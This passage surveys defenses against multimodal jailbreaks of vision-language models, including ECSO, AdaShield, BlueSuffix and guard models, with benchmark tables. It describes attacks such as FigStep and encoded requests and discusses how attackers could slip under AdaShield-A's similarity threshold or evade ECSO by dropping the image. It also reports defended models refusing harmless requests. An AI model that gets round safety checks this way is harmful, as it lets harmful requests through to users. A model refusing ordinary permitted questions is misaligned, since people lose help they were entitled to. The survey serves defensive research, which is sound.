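### Results on MM-SafetyBench

The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmless replies on eight categories of MM-SafetyBench. "Text image" means an image containing only the harmful phrase, written as text. "Picture and text" adds a generated picture of the subject. The text-only column gives results for an equivalent typed question with no image.

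| Category | Text only | Text image, direct | Text image, ECSO | Picture and text, direct | Picture and text, ECSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 94.9% | 22.7% | 96.9% | 25.8% | 92.8% |
| Hate speech | 93.9% | 56.4% | 87.7% | 51.5% | 90.2% |
| Malware | 47.7% | 31.8% | 86.4% | 38.6% | 84.1% |
| Physical harm | 71.5% | 40.3% | 88.9% | 41.0% | 84.7% |
| Economic harm | 97.5% | 86.9% | 97.5% | 86.9% | 96.7% |
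| Fraud | 85.7% | 28.6% | 89.0% | 33.1% | 85.1% |
| Pornography | 88.1% | 76.2% | 88.1% | 69.7% | 76.2% |
| Privacy violation | 75.5% | 41.7% | 87.8% | 43.9% | 81.3% |
| Mean | 81.9% | 48.1% | 90.3% | 48.8% | 86.4% |

The means for direct prompting are recalculated from the figures for the eight categories, because the means Gou and colleagues print, 31.7% and 32.1%, don't match those figures. The gains they state, 42.2 and 37.6 points, are consistent with the recalculated means.

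The harmless rate rose from 85.0% to 95.4% on generated pictures that contained no text. LLaVA was already fairly safe on these images, partly because it failed to recognize the harmful intent. In one case, it responded to a picture about hacking with advice on setting up a workspace for a computer project.

ECSO did better than the text-only baseline, although its final step is also text-only. The difference was largest for malware, where LLaVA gave harmless replies to only 47.7% of typed questions. Gou and colleagues attribute ECSO's advantage to the words "HARMLESS and ETHICAL", which the baseline prompt lacks. The gains in the table therefore combine the effects of removing the image and adding a safety instruction. Gou and colleagues also tried adding the instruction to direct requests with the image still attached, which helped but did not solve the problem.

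ECSO made almost no difference in the five categories that Gou and colleagues left out of their main results: political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice. With picture and text, LLaVA's mean harmless rate in these categories went from 2.2% to 2.5%. LLaVA scored only 10.5% even on the typed versions, and ECSO can't restore refusals that the text model never learned. Under the benchmark's rules, the model should avoid political opinions and add disclaimers to professional advice, so many of the failures may be fairly minor.

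### What each step contributes

Gou and colleagues tested whether ECSO needs to remove the image by putting it back in the final step, next to the caption. LLaVA's harmless rate on VLSafe fell from 91.8% to 85.6%. ECSO had raised the rate by 71.3 points, from about 20%, so most of the gain remained with the image present. The caption, the safety instruction and the second attempt evidently accounted for most of the improvement on VLSafe, although the paper concludes that removing the image is the key to safer answers. The image mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, where it carries the harmful content.

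ECSO hardly affected ordinary use. On three benchmarks of harmless questions, the five models wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.59% of their own drafts. No model's score on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, fell by more than 0.6 points. Refusing every flagged request, instead of writing a caption and trying again, lowered LLaVA's score on MM-Vet from 30.6 to 30.0.

These scores show that ECSO rarely replaces a harmless image, but they reveal little about how well a model answers from a caption when ECSO does replace the image. In one example, LLaVA was asked about the positions of two elephants. It answered correctly from a caption written with the question in mind, but wrongly from a generic caption that left the positions out. The benchmarks consist of everyday questions, so they also don't show how often ECSO flags harmless requests that sound dangerous.

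### Letting a text model judge the request

Guo and colleagues' LLM-Pipeline puts a separate text model in front of the VLM to classify the typed request as safe or unsafe. If the request is safe, the VLM answers it using the original image. Otherwise, the system refuses. In a second version, another VLM captions the image first so that the text model can take the image's content into account.

Reading the request alone works well when the harm is in the typed text. On VLSafe, Llama-3.1-8B let only 0.7% of the harmful requests through. On FigStep, the attack that shows a forbidden instruction as a list to fill in, it let 26.2% through. That fell to 7.6% when the model's prompt warned about the relevant category of harm, but an operator wouldn't know the category in advance. Guo and colleagues class FigStep's typed instructions as harmful, although the attack's typed prompt is usually innocuous,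 so the FigStep figures may be too favourable.

The typed prompts in MM-SafetyBench are mostly harmless, so the text model depends on the caption. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) with and without captions when no warning about the category is given.

| Text model | Text image, no caption | Text image, caption | Picture and text, no caption | Picture and text, caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
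| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.7% | 38.3% | 80.1% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 87.6% | 86.7% | 85.5% | 79.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.9% | 49.7% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.3% | 56.7% | 41.8% | 58.6% |

Captions helped Llama-3.1-8B a lot, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B only a little, and Qwen2.5 not at all. Some of this difference comes from the scoring, which checks for stock refusal phrases. Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 often refused without using those phrases, and the scoring counted these refusals as successful attacks. They also found that this kind of scoring agreed with the guard model Llama Guard about as often as chance would predict.

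Guo and colleagues present LLM-Pipeline as evidence that the benchmarks are too easy, not as a better defense. An unmodified text model already does well on several of them. On VLGuard, which pairs the same harmless images with both harmful and harmless questions, LLM-Pipeline gave LLaVA-1.5 a better balance of safety and helpfulness than safety fine-tuning did.

### A re-test with encoded requests

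ECSO's original tests used harmful requests in plain language. In August 2026, *0%, 45%, or 99%*, the guardrail study by Zhang and colleagues, tested ECSO against requests disguised in two ways, neither of which was designed to defeat it. One splits the request into words and hides them in code that the model has to complete. The other rewrites the request as a problem in formal logic.

ECSO inserts the user's request into its prompts for judging, captioning and answering again. A live service has only the encoded request, but test software also stores the original, and the reference code that Zhang and colleagues examined makes it easy to insert the original by mistake. They measured the attack success rate with each version, using 100 requests per test. They attached an unrelated image to each request because their version of ECSO does nothing without an image.

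| Model and encoding | No defense, no image | No defense, image | ECSO, inserts plain request | ECSO, inserts encoded request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, code | 57% | 50% | 12% | 48% |
| InternVL3-8B, logic | 39% | 50% | 26% | 43% |
| Pixtral-12B, code | 60% | 53% | 29% | 52% |
| Pixtral-12B, logic | 51% | 43% | 35% | 47% |

ECSO lowered the attack success rate by 8 to 38 percentage points with the plain request, and the drop was statistically significant in three of the four tests. With only the encoded request, the rate changed by −2, −7, −1 and +4 points, and none of these changes was significant.

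In the first two columns, the encoded requests worked about as well without an image as with one. This suggests that ECSO failed because removing the image did not make the model more likely to refuse them.

ECSO did better on some commercial models. Zhang and colleagues compared encoded requests sent without an image, which ECSO doesn't apply to, with the same requests sent with an unrelated image. ASR fell significantly in three of seven comparisons, by 15 to 27 points. The largest drop was on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 46% to 19% with the logic encoding. The image itself may explain part of this drop, since adding one without any defense lowered that model's ASR from 47% to 38% in an earlier run.

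A blank white image was also enough to trigger the defense. With only that image attached, ECSO cut the code attack's success on Gemini 2.0 Flash from 76% to 23% when it could insert the plain request. The image contained nothing harmful for ECSO to find, so its only effect was to make the extra steps run. An attacker can avoid those steps by typing the encoded request without an image, unless the operator also runs the checks on text-only requests.

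### Which step benefited from the plain request

Zhang and colleagues then used the plain request in one step at a time and kept the encoded request in the others. They expected the judging step to matter most because it determines whether ECSO intervenes.

| Model and encoding | Plain request in no step | Judging only | Captioning only | Final answer only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, code | 48% | 45% | 43% | 30% | 12% |
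| InternVL3-8B, logic | 43% | 46% | 48% | 49% | 26% |
| Pixtral-12B, code | 52% | 49% | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| Pixtral-12B, logic | 47% | 51% | 47% | 44% | 35% |

Only the final answer made a significant difference, and only for the code encoding. The plain request replaced the attacker's prompt with one the model could already refuse, rather than making ECSO noticeably better at detecting the attack. The test therefore no longer measured a defense against encoded requests.

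These results come from one group's preprint, and most concern two fairly small open models. When the group repeated the experiment, the gap between inserting the plain request and inserting the encoded one shrank from 23 to 10 points for Pixtral with the code encoding. The other three gaps changed by at most 4 points. The results show that an attacker can get past ECSO with an existing disguise. They don't contradict the results of Gou and colleagues, who used harmful requests that the models could read directly.

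### The three test inputs

Caption conversion can stop a harmful answer only if the harmful content appears in the typed question or the caption and the text model then refuses. For the model to remain useful, the caption must also contain the information needed to answer harmless questions. How likely these conditions are to hold depends on the input.

For input A, the perturbed photo with a typed harmful question, the caption doesn't need to convey the harmful request because the question already states it. VLSafe's inputs are similar but unperturbed, and ECSO made 91.8% of LLaVA's replies to them harmless. However, ECSO's judging and captioning steps also receive the perturbed photo, so an attack can affect them. Gou and colleagues show one such attack on MiniGPT-4, in which the caption was a hateful rant about humanity. The final step still refused, but an attacker who knew about ECSO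 could optimize the photo to make the model approve its own draft, which Gou and colleagues did not test. An operator could judge drafts without the image, which was about as accurate in their tests. LLM-Pipeline without captions also avoids the problem, since its text model never receives the photo.

Whether the defense stops input B, the harmful request written in the image, depends on the caption. ECSO's results on text images suggest that even older VLMs usually copy large, plain text into their captions. But the caption prompt also includes the user's instruction, here to answer the question in the image, so the model may start answering instead of describing. When captioning a FigStep image, Qwen-VL-Chat quoted the forbidden title and also made up entries for the empty list. If the attacker encodes the text in the image, an accurate caption will contain only the encoded version, and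 the re-test suggests that the model may well answer it. An operator can also pass a transcript of the image to a separate guard model, so that the defense doesn't rely on the VLM to refuse.

ECSO usually won't replace input C, the medicine label, with a caption, because the draft answer is harmless. If the model flags its draft anyway, the final answer depends on whether the caption gives the right dose. Including the question in the caption prompt should help, but the text model can't check a wrong number against the label. A system that captioned every image would run this risk with every label. LLM-Pipeline sends the original image to the VLM whenever it accepts the request, so the VLM still receives the small print.

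### Models trained on images and text together

All five VLMs tested with ECSO consist of a language model with a vision encoder attached. Most of these language models had learned to refuse harmful text before they learned to use images, so ECSO could rely on that earlier training. A model such as Qwen3.5, which learned from text and images together, has no earlier text-only version.

Caption conversion could still help such a model if its safety training used mostly text. If the training covered images equally well, the model would refuse just as often with the image present, and a caption would only remove detail. None of these experiments distinguishes the two cases, but repeating the VLSafe test on a model of this kind, with and without the photos, would be an easy way to do so.

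Some recent models still refuse more often when a harmful request is given as text, as the MMAligner experiments showed for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. But Gemini-3-Flash failed to refuse nearly a third of the harmful requests even as text, so a perfect caption would not have made it refuse those.

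## Defensive prompts

ECSO's final step removes the image and asks the model for a harmless and ethical answer. With a defensive prompt, the operator keeps the image and only adds a warning to the text. This takes little extra compute and works through an API, but it assumes that the model can recognize the harm when prompted to look for it.

### AdaShield's fixed warning

Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *AdaShield*, a paper from the ECCV 2024 conference, designed defensive prompts against readable attacks such as FigStep. The simpler version, AdaShield-S, puts the same warning in front of every question. The warning tells the model to search the image for text or objects that suggest harmful activity, then to consider the image and the instruction together. If the content is unethical, illegal or dangerous, the model should answer "I am sorry". Otherwise it should carry out the instruction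 safely. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\hat{Q}=P_s\oplus Q$$

where Q is the user's question, P_s is the warning and ⊕ joins the two texts. The image stays the same.

Small changes in the wording of a defensive prompt had large effects. When Wang and colleagues replaced "I am sorry" with an instruction not to engage, FigStep's attack success rate (ASR) on CogVLM rose from 0% to 80.77%. When they cut the closing sentence about carrying out the instruction, CogVLM's score on the ordinary questions in MM-Vet fell from 45.9 to 14.3. The best wording also depends on the model. A shorter warning that only asks for a check of the image cut FigStep's ASR on LLaVA-1.5-13B to 0.23%, versus 26.05% with the full warning, but it did worse than the full warning on CogVLM.

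### A warning chosen for each input

The adaptive version, AdaShield-A, prepares a pool of warnings in advance:

1. Send a known attack to the protected model, together with the current warning.
2. If the reply contains no refusal phrase, show the failed warning and the reply to a second language model, Vicuna-13B, which rewrites the warning. Repeat until the protected model refuses.
3. Try the new warning on a few other attacks and discard it if it works poorly on them.
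4. Have GPT-4 rephrase the warnings that pass, and store each one with the attack that produced it.

This took only 50 attacks from FigStep and 156 from MM-SafetyBench. When a new input t arrives, CLIP turns its text and its image into two vectors, which AdaShield-A joins end to end into one vector z_t. It does the same for every stored attack i and picks the closest:

$$i^*=\arg\max_i \cos(z_t,z_i),\qquad \text{add } P_{i^*}\ \text{only if } \cos(z_t,z_{i^*})>\beta$$

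*Appendix For AdaShield* sets the similarity threshold β at 0.7. If no stored attack is that similar to the input, AdaShield-A treats the input as harmless and adds no defensive prompt. A higher threshold leaves more harmless inputs unchanged but lets more attacks through.

If the text and image vectors have equal length, the combined similarity is the average of the text and image similarities. An input that scores 0.9 on text and 0.6 on its image averages 0.75 and gets a warning, while one that scores 0.8 and 0.5 averages 0.65 and gets none. FigStep uses the same typed prompt throughout, so its test attacks match the stored ones almost perfectly on text. This makes retrieval much easier than it would be for an unfamiliar attack.

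Choosing the closest warning mattered less than having good warnings. LLaVA's attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench was 18.20% with a random warning from the pool and 15.22% with the closest one. The threshold is probably the more useful part of the retrieval step, because it determines when a question gets no warning.

### Results on readable attacks

The table gives ASR under two scoring methods. Keyword scoring counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no refusal phrase. The GPT judge checks whether the reply breaks the safety rules for its topic. Higher MM-Vet scores are better.

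| Model | Defense | FigStep, keywords | FigStep, GPT judge | MM-SafetyBench, keywords | MM-SafetyBench, GPT judge | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 70.47% | 87.21% | 75.75% | 67.71% | 36.8 |
| | Fixed | 26.05% | 35.58% | 24.43% | 20.61% | 35.2 |
| | Adaptive | 10.47% | 22.33% | 15.22% | 15.43% | 36.3 |
| CogVLM | None | 85.19% | 62.74% | 83.62% | 71.80% | 50.0 |
| | Fixed | 0.00% | 0.00% | 16.07% | 9.11% | 45.9 |
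| | Adaptive | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.37% | 1.43% | 51.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | None | 95.71% | 3.33% | 65.75% | 23.92% | 14.8 |
| | Fixed | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.4 |
| | Adaptive | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 13.9 |

CogVLM's results are strong under both kinds of scoring. LLaVA's are weaker than the keyword figures suggest, since the GPT judge found more than twice as many harmful replies to FigStep under the adaptive defense as keyword scoring did. MiniGPT-v2's fall from 95.71% to 0% under keyword scoring is very weak evidence that the defense made it safer, because the judge found harmful content in only 3.33% of its undefended replies. AdaShield mostly replaced harmless replies with apologies.

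*MMJ-Bench* (2024) independently tested both prompts on six models, and its results support the main finding. On MM-SafetyBench, the fixed warning lowered the average attack success rate by 18.7 points to 3.5%, and the adaptive version lowered it by 20.2 points to 2.0%.

The adaptive version's advantage depends on preparing it for the right model and topics. When LLaVA used warnings developed for CogVLM, its ASR was 22.26% on MM-SafetyBench and 25.43% on FigStep, barely better than with the fixed warning. An operator who switches models should expect to rebuild the pool of warnings. Leaving out harder topics such as law, finance and health during preparation raised ASR on those topics from 16.82% to 27.38%.

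AdaShield-A is also fast. It increased LLaVA's average time on harmless requests from 1.76 to 1.82 seconds and cut the time on harmful ones from 9.40 to 1.46 seconds, presumably because refusals are short.

### Apologies that count as refusals

AdaShield tells the model to say "I am sorry", which keyword scoring counts as a refusal. The list of refusal phrases also includes "avoid" and "Hello!", which could easily appear in a harmful answer. Keyword scoring makes the experiments on prompt wording hard to interpret. A warning that doesn't ask for an apology may score worse partly because the model refuses in words that aren't on the list.

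Guo and colleagues showed how misleading it can be to count replies containing "I'm sorry" as refusals. They told three VLMs to answer every question and then add "I'm sorry", and FigStep's attack success rate fell almost to zero. On MM-Vet, whose questions are all harmless, the same scoring classed nearly every reply as a refusal, although InternVL2's answers were almost as accurate as before.

AdaShield does more than add apologies, since a GPT judge also found far fewer harmful replies from LLaVA and CogVLM. But if a defensive prompt is evaluated only with keyword scores, added apologies could account for the entire measured improvement.

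### Refusals of harmless requests

Guo and colleagues also asked models protected by AdaShield-S to describe harmless images, and the models often refused. They also refused many MM-SafetyBench questions that the benchmark's creators had reworded to remove the harmful content. Some of those refusals may be reasonable, because certain questions make no sense without the original picture.

On MiniGPT-v2, the fixed warning cut the MM-Vet score by about 90%. The adaptive version, AdaShield-A, avoided most of this loss, but MM-Vet is an easy test for it because everyday questions rarely resemble stored attacks, so AdaShield-A usually adds no warning. Harmless questions that look like attacks are harder for it to handle.

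Input C, the medicine label with a question about the dose, could be one of these. MM-SafetyBench counts health consultation as an unsafe topic, so AdaShield-A's preparation includes attacks about health. One of AdaShield-A's warnings about financial questions tells the model to begin with "I am sorry" and offer no suggestions. If the label question is close enough to a stored health attack, and the health warning is equally strict, the model will refuse to read out the dose. Gupta and Chakraborty found that safety instructions make VLMs decline questions they can answer, which suggests that this is a realistic worry.

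### BlueSuffix and UniGuard

*BlueSuffix* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trains a small language model to write a new defensive prompt for each request. The system first cleans the image with DiffPure. GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B then checks the typed prompt for hidden risks and, if it finds any, rewrites the prompt to make them easier to recognize. Finally, the small model, a version of GPT-2, adds a short suffix as a hint or reminder.

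Zhao and colleagues trained the suffix generator π by reinforcement learning:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[R(y)-\lambda\,D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is the rewritten prompt, s is the suffix and y is the VLM's reply. The reward R is 1 if GPT-4o judges the reply harmless and 0 otherwise. The second term keeps the generator close to the original GPT-2, π_ref, and λ sets how strongly. All the training prompts were jailbreaks and any refusal earned the full reward, so this objective does not directly discourage the generator from causing refusals of harmless requests.

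The training attack, BAP, combines a perturbed image with a reworded harmful prompt, much like input A. The table shows its attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench questions.

| Model | No defense | DiffPure | Safety prompt | DiffPure and safety prompt | BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.02% | 32.47% | 28.36% | 11.84% | 4.65% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 62.26% | 22.83% | 21.42% | 16.07% | 9.37% |
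| InstructBLIP | 58.48% | 25.25% | 22.68% | 19.29% | 6.78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40.98% | 2.73% | 2.22% | 2.92% | 0.47% |

BlueSuffix did best on every model and reduced the attack success rate to zero on four attacks it had not been trained on. On Gemini, however, an ordinary safety prompt alone achieved nearly all of the reduction. BlueSuffix did less well on MiniGPT-4 against new harmful questions written in plain language and paired with clean images, where it lowered the attack success rate only from 29.15% to 16.95%.

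Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts separately. The rewriting step alone beat the safety prompt, and the suffix generator alone did about as well as the rewriting step. The two together did much better than either alone. Adding the suffix to rewriting helped more than adding image cleaning with DiffPure, even against an attack that uses a perturbation. Rewriting sometimes made a jailbreak stronger. Training the generator without the two cleaning steps still gave good protection, but the resulting suffixes interfered more with harmless requests.

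The paper's claim that the suffix draws on both text and image is less convincing. The generator receives only the text, and images influence it only through the rewards during training. As evidence, Zhao and colleagues report that the mutual information between the input and the reply (how much one reveals about the other) rises from 4.37 to 4.47 when they count the suffix as part of the input. But adding something to the input can never lower mutual information, so a small rise is little evidence that the suffix draws on the image.

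This matters for input B, where the harmful request appears only in the image. The rewriting model and the suffix generator would both receive only the text "Answer the question shown in the image." They could add a general reminder but couldn't mention the specific harm. None of the six attacks in the paper hides the request this way.

On 500 harmless questions, LLaVA gave a proper answer 81.6% of the time without a defense, 78.0% with BlueSuffix and 74.8% with the safety prompt. The questions came from a text-only benchmark, and each had a harmless image attached, so the test can't show whether DiffPure had erased details needed to answer questions about the image.

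UniGuard, which adds noise to the image and a suffix to the prompt, did little against MML's scrambled requests. A reminder to refuse probably helps little if the model doesn't recognize the request as harmful while decoding it.

### Better judgment or more refusals?

A warning could help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it could just make the model refuse more of everything. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, tried to separate these effects. They asked LLaVA-1.5-13B whether it would refuse each request and recorded the probability it gave to refusing, p(x) without a defense and p_δ(x) with one. They then measured

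$$\text{Shift}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[p_\delta(x)-p(x)\big],\qquad \text{Distance change}=D(P^{\delta}_{\text{harmless}},P^{\delta}_{\text{harmful}})-D(P_{\text{harmless}},P_{\text{harmful}})$$

The shift in refusal probability is calculated separately for harmful and harmless requests. P is the distribution of refusal probabilities within each group, and D measures how far apart the two distributions are. For example, if the average refusal probability starts at 0.3 for harmful requests and 0.1 for harmless ones, a defense that raises these to 0.5 and 0.3 makes the model more cautious but not clearly better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Raising only the average for harmful requests would widen the gap between the groups.

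Safety reminders, which Long and colleagues say include AdaShield, mainly produced the first effect. Methods that restate the request, for example by adding a caption or asking the model to analyse the user's intention, widened the gap.

Reminders performed better when judged by the model's actual replies. The next table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-13B on MM-SafetyBench and on MOSSBench, which contains harmless requests that look harmful.

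| Defense | MM-SafetyBench, harmful stopped | MM-SafetyBench, harmless answered | MOSSBench, harmful stopped | MOSSBench, harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 97% | 30% | 96% |
| Reminder to be responsible | 18% | 96% | 47% | 92% |
| Reminder with examples | 25% | 96% | 52% | 92% |
| Added caption | 12% | 97% | 27% | 94% |
| Intention analysis | 11% | 96% | 26% | 97% |

On MOSSBench, the model given the reminder with examples stopped 22 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the undefended model and answered only 4 points fewer of the harmless ones. With intention analysis, the model answered one point more of the harmless requests than it did undefended, but stopped fewer of the harmful ones.

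These results are consistent with the probabilities. If harmful requests start closer than harmless ones to the point where the model refuses, a reminder that pushes both equally toward refusal will make the model refuse more of the harmful ones. A reminder can therefore be worth using even if it doesn't make the model better at telling the two apart. But the model will refuse more harmless requests when they also start near that point, or when the operator strengthens the warning. MiniGPT-v2's collapse under AdaShield-S looks like an extreme case of this. Even with the better reminder, LLaVA still answered three quarters of the harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench.

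### Harm spread over a conversation

All of these tests use a single question. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,032 three-turn dialogues about images, and the user's intent depends on the whole conversation. One image shows people near the edge of a cliff. The user asks what a person in a red jacket is doing, then who is closest to the edge, and finally which part of the rock might fail under weight. In the harmless version, the last question is about safety equipment. Other dialogues start with an openly harmful aim and continue with questions that sound ordinary.

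Liu and colleagues tested 15 models, which tended either to miss gradual risks or to refuse harmless conversations. They also tested five defenses, including AdaShield-A, and concluded that the defenses fixed some failures but created new conflicts between safety and helpfulness.

AdaShield-A is particularly weak here because its retrieval step was designed for one question and one image. The question about the rock is unlikely to resemble any stored attack, so the system may add no warning. A fixed warning would appear on every turn, but the model would still have to connect the questions, and every harmless conversation would also include the warning.

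### Attackers who expect the warning

Wang and colleagues did not test AdaShield against an attacker who knows about it. They designed it only for readable attacks and left perturbation attacks to future work. An attacker with the model's weights could easily include the fixed warning when optimizing an image, since the warning is just more text in the prompt and doesn't hide gradients or introduce randomness.

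An attacker could also exploit the adaptive version, AdaShield-A, because it adds no warning when the similarity falls below 0.7. CLIP is public, and anyone can build a similar pool from the published attacks, so an attacker could change the typed prompt or the picture until the similarity is below that threshold. An operator could close this gap by using the fixed warning whenever nothing in the pool matches, but that would bring back the extra refusals that the threshold prevents.

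BlueSuffix has had one adaptive test. Zhao and colleagues ran the BAP attack again on images and prompts that BlueSuffix had already processed, then passed the results through BlueSuffix again. The average attack success rate on LLaVA rose from 4.65% to 5.64%. This is only partly reassuring, because they did not describe an attack that searches for inputs that get through all three parts of BlueSuffix together.

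The best evidence about determined attackers still comes from Nasr and colleagues' tests on text models, where adaptive attacks got past all three defensive prompts. A useful first test for VLMs would use an automated search with access to the full AdaShield warning to revise FigStep images and their typed prompts over a few hundred queries. A judge would evaluate each reply in full.

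## Guard models that read images and text

A defensive prompt relies on the model under attack to refuse harmful requests, but a guard model checks requests separately and can stop a harmful one that the protected model would have answered. Most recent guards for images are VLMs fine-tuned to return a short verdict rather than hold a conversation.

### The task and the threshold

A guard G receives a policy P that lists what counts as unsafe, together with an image v, a prompt x and, if the model has already replied, its answer a. It returns a label y and, for unsafe content, the category c that the content violates:

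$$(y,c)=G(P,v,x,a),\qquad y\in\{\text{safe},\text{unsafe}\}$$

Operators can place a guard at three points. Screening the input saves the computation of answering blocked requests, but the guard has to judge each request without knowing how the model would respond. Screening the text answer lets the guard judge the actual response, but the operator has to hold the answer back until the check finishes. If the system produces pictures, a guard such as Google's ShieldGemma 2 can also screen those before the user receives them.

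A guard built on a language model usually writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word. The probabilities it gives to these two words can be turned into a score:

$$s=\frac{p(\text{unsafe})}{p(\text{safe})+p(\text{unsafe})},\qquad \text{block if } s\ge\tau$$

Suppose a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.24 and "safe" 0.56, with the rest spread over other words. The score is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56) = 0.30, so the input passes if the threshold τ is 0.5 and is blocked if τ is 0.25. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

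*VLMShield* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off for a small detector, using harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench and ordinary questions from MM-Vet. The detector's threshold appears to apply to the probability that an input is harmless, so the table gives the equivalent threshold for the probability of harm.

| Block when the probability of harm exceeds | Attacks missed | Harmless questions blocked |
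|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10.04% | 0.00% |
| 0.6 | 5.27% | 0.66% |
| 0.5 | 0.00% | 3.67% |
| 0.4 | 0.00% | 9.54% |
| 0.3 | 0.00% | 16.16% |

On these data, 0.5 is clearly the best of the five settings, since going lower only adds false alarms. But the perfect score may not hold up, because elsewhere in the same paper the detector misses 0.71% of MM-SafetyBench attacks, apparently at the same setting. An operator should choose the threshold on a sample of its own traffic, since one that separates these two test sets may not separate real attacks from real questions.

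### Llama Guard 3 Vision

*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta built its first guard model for images and what errors the model makes. The developers started from Llama 3.2 Vision, a general VLM with 11 billion parameters. Their policy has 13 categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm, sexual content and elections.

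For the training data, people wrote prompts to go with images, and Meta's Llama models generated safe answers and, when jailbroken, unsafe ones. Either a person or the much larger Llama 3.1 405B labelled each example. The final set had 22,500 examples for judging prompts and 40,034 for judging answers, including text-only examples paired with dummy images. Each prompt came with one image, so the guard was not trained on requests that spread their meaning over several images.

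The next table gives the results on Meta's internal test set. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Guard | Task | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Prompts | 89.1% | 62.3% | 0.733 | 5.2% |
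| GPT-4o | Prompts | 54.4% | 84.3% | 0.661 | 48.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Answers | 96.1% | 91.6% | 0.938 | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | Answers | 57.9% | 78.8% | 0.667 | 24.3% |

The guard missed more than a third of the harmful prompts but only about one harmful answer in twelve. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguous prompts. If someone sends a photo of several objects and asks "how do I buy this", whether the request is safe depends on which object they mean. The answer usually resolves the ambiguity, so they recommend checking answers in such cases.

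The comparison with GPT-4o is less informative than it looks. GPT-4o sometimes refused to classify an item, and each refusal was counted as "unsafe", which probably inflated its false alarms. Llama Guard 3 Vision also had an advantage because the team that trained it wrote the test.

About 41% of the test prompts were harmful, calculated from the figures in the table. As with JailGuard, a much smaller share of flags would be correct where attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, precision would fall from 89% to about 1%.

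Accuracy also varied by category. For answers, F1 was 0.995 on indiscriminate weapons, 0.764 on specialized advice and 0.698 on child exploitation. Specialized advice includes medical advice, so the guard might block a correct reply about the medicine label in input C.

An operator can try to avoid this by leaving the category out of the policy, which the guard receives in its prompt. During training, Chi and colleagues randomly removed categories and shuffled their numbering so that the guard would follow the list it was given. However, they describe removing only categories that the example did not violate. These examples therefore included no cases where removing a category changed the correct label from unsafe to safe, which is the change the pharmacy operator needs.

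### How the early guards did on other tests

Meta followed Llama Guard 3 Vision with Llama Guard 4 in 2025, and several groups have since released guards with better published results. *SingGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard developed at Ant Group, has the broadest comparison. It reports average F1 on eight test sets that combine images with text and on six that contain only images.

| Model | Images with text | Images only |
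|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, a general VLM | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.1, a general VLM | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| SingGuard-8B | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Llama Guard 3 Vision did far worse here than on Meta's own test. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, reproduced the low scores when they tested both Meta guards on VLGuard, finding F1 scores of 0.35 and 0.65, compared with 0.34 and 0.65 in the Ant Group tests. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, also found Llama Guard 4 weak on a different mix of image tests, with an average F1 of 0.39 on prompts and 0.43 on answers. However, all three groups were promoting their own guards.

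Part of the gap comes from differences in how guards and tests define unsafe content. On a set of weapon photos, Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 of 0.0025, meaning it flagged almost none of them. But Meta's policy covers help with violence and weapons production, and a photo of a gun does not obviously violate it. The guard may have recognized the guns and correctly applied Meta's policy, which differs from the test's criteria.

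Familiarity with a test also improves a guard's score. On the user requests in MMDS, a collection of harmful and harmless conversations about images, LLaVAShield and SingGuard-8B both had an F1 of 0.99, while no other open guard in the comparison exceeded 0.68. LLaVAShield's developers built MMDS, and SingGuard-8B's training data included part of it. The Ant Group team kept the official test examples out of training, but a guard can still learn how a dataset's creators distinguish safe from unsafe content. SingGuard's lead of 0.41 over Llama Guard 4 on images with text is therefore probably larger than the difference an operator would find on new material.

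F1 can also hide false alarms. MM-SafetyBench consists of harmful requests, so unless the testers added harmless ones, a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect F1. ShieldGemma 2 had an F1 of 0.97 on that set but 0.53 on UnsafeBench, which contains only images. The image-only tests are the closest evidence here of how well ShieldGemma 2 would screen generated images, but they are indirect, since most use photographs or memes.

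### Reasoning before the verdict

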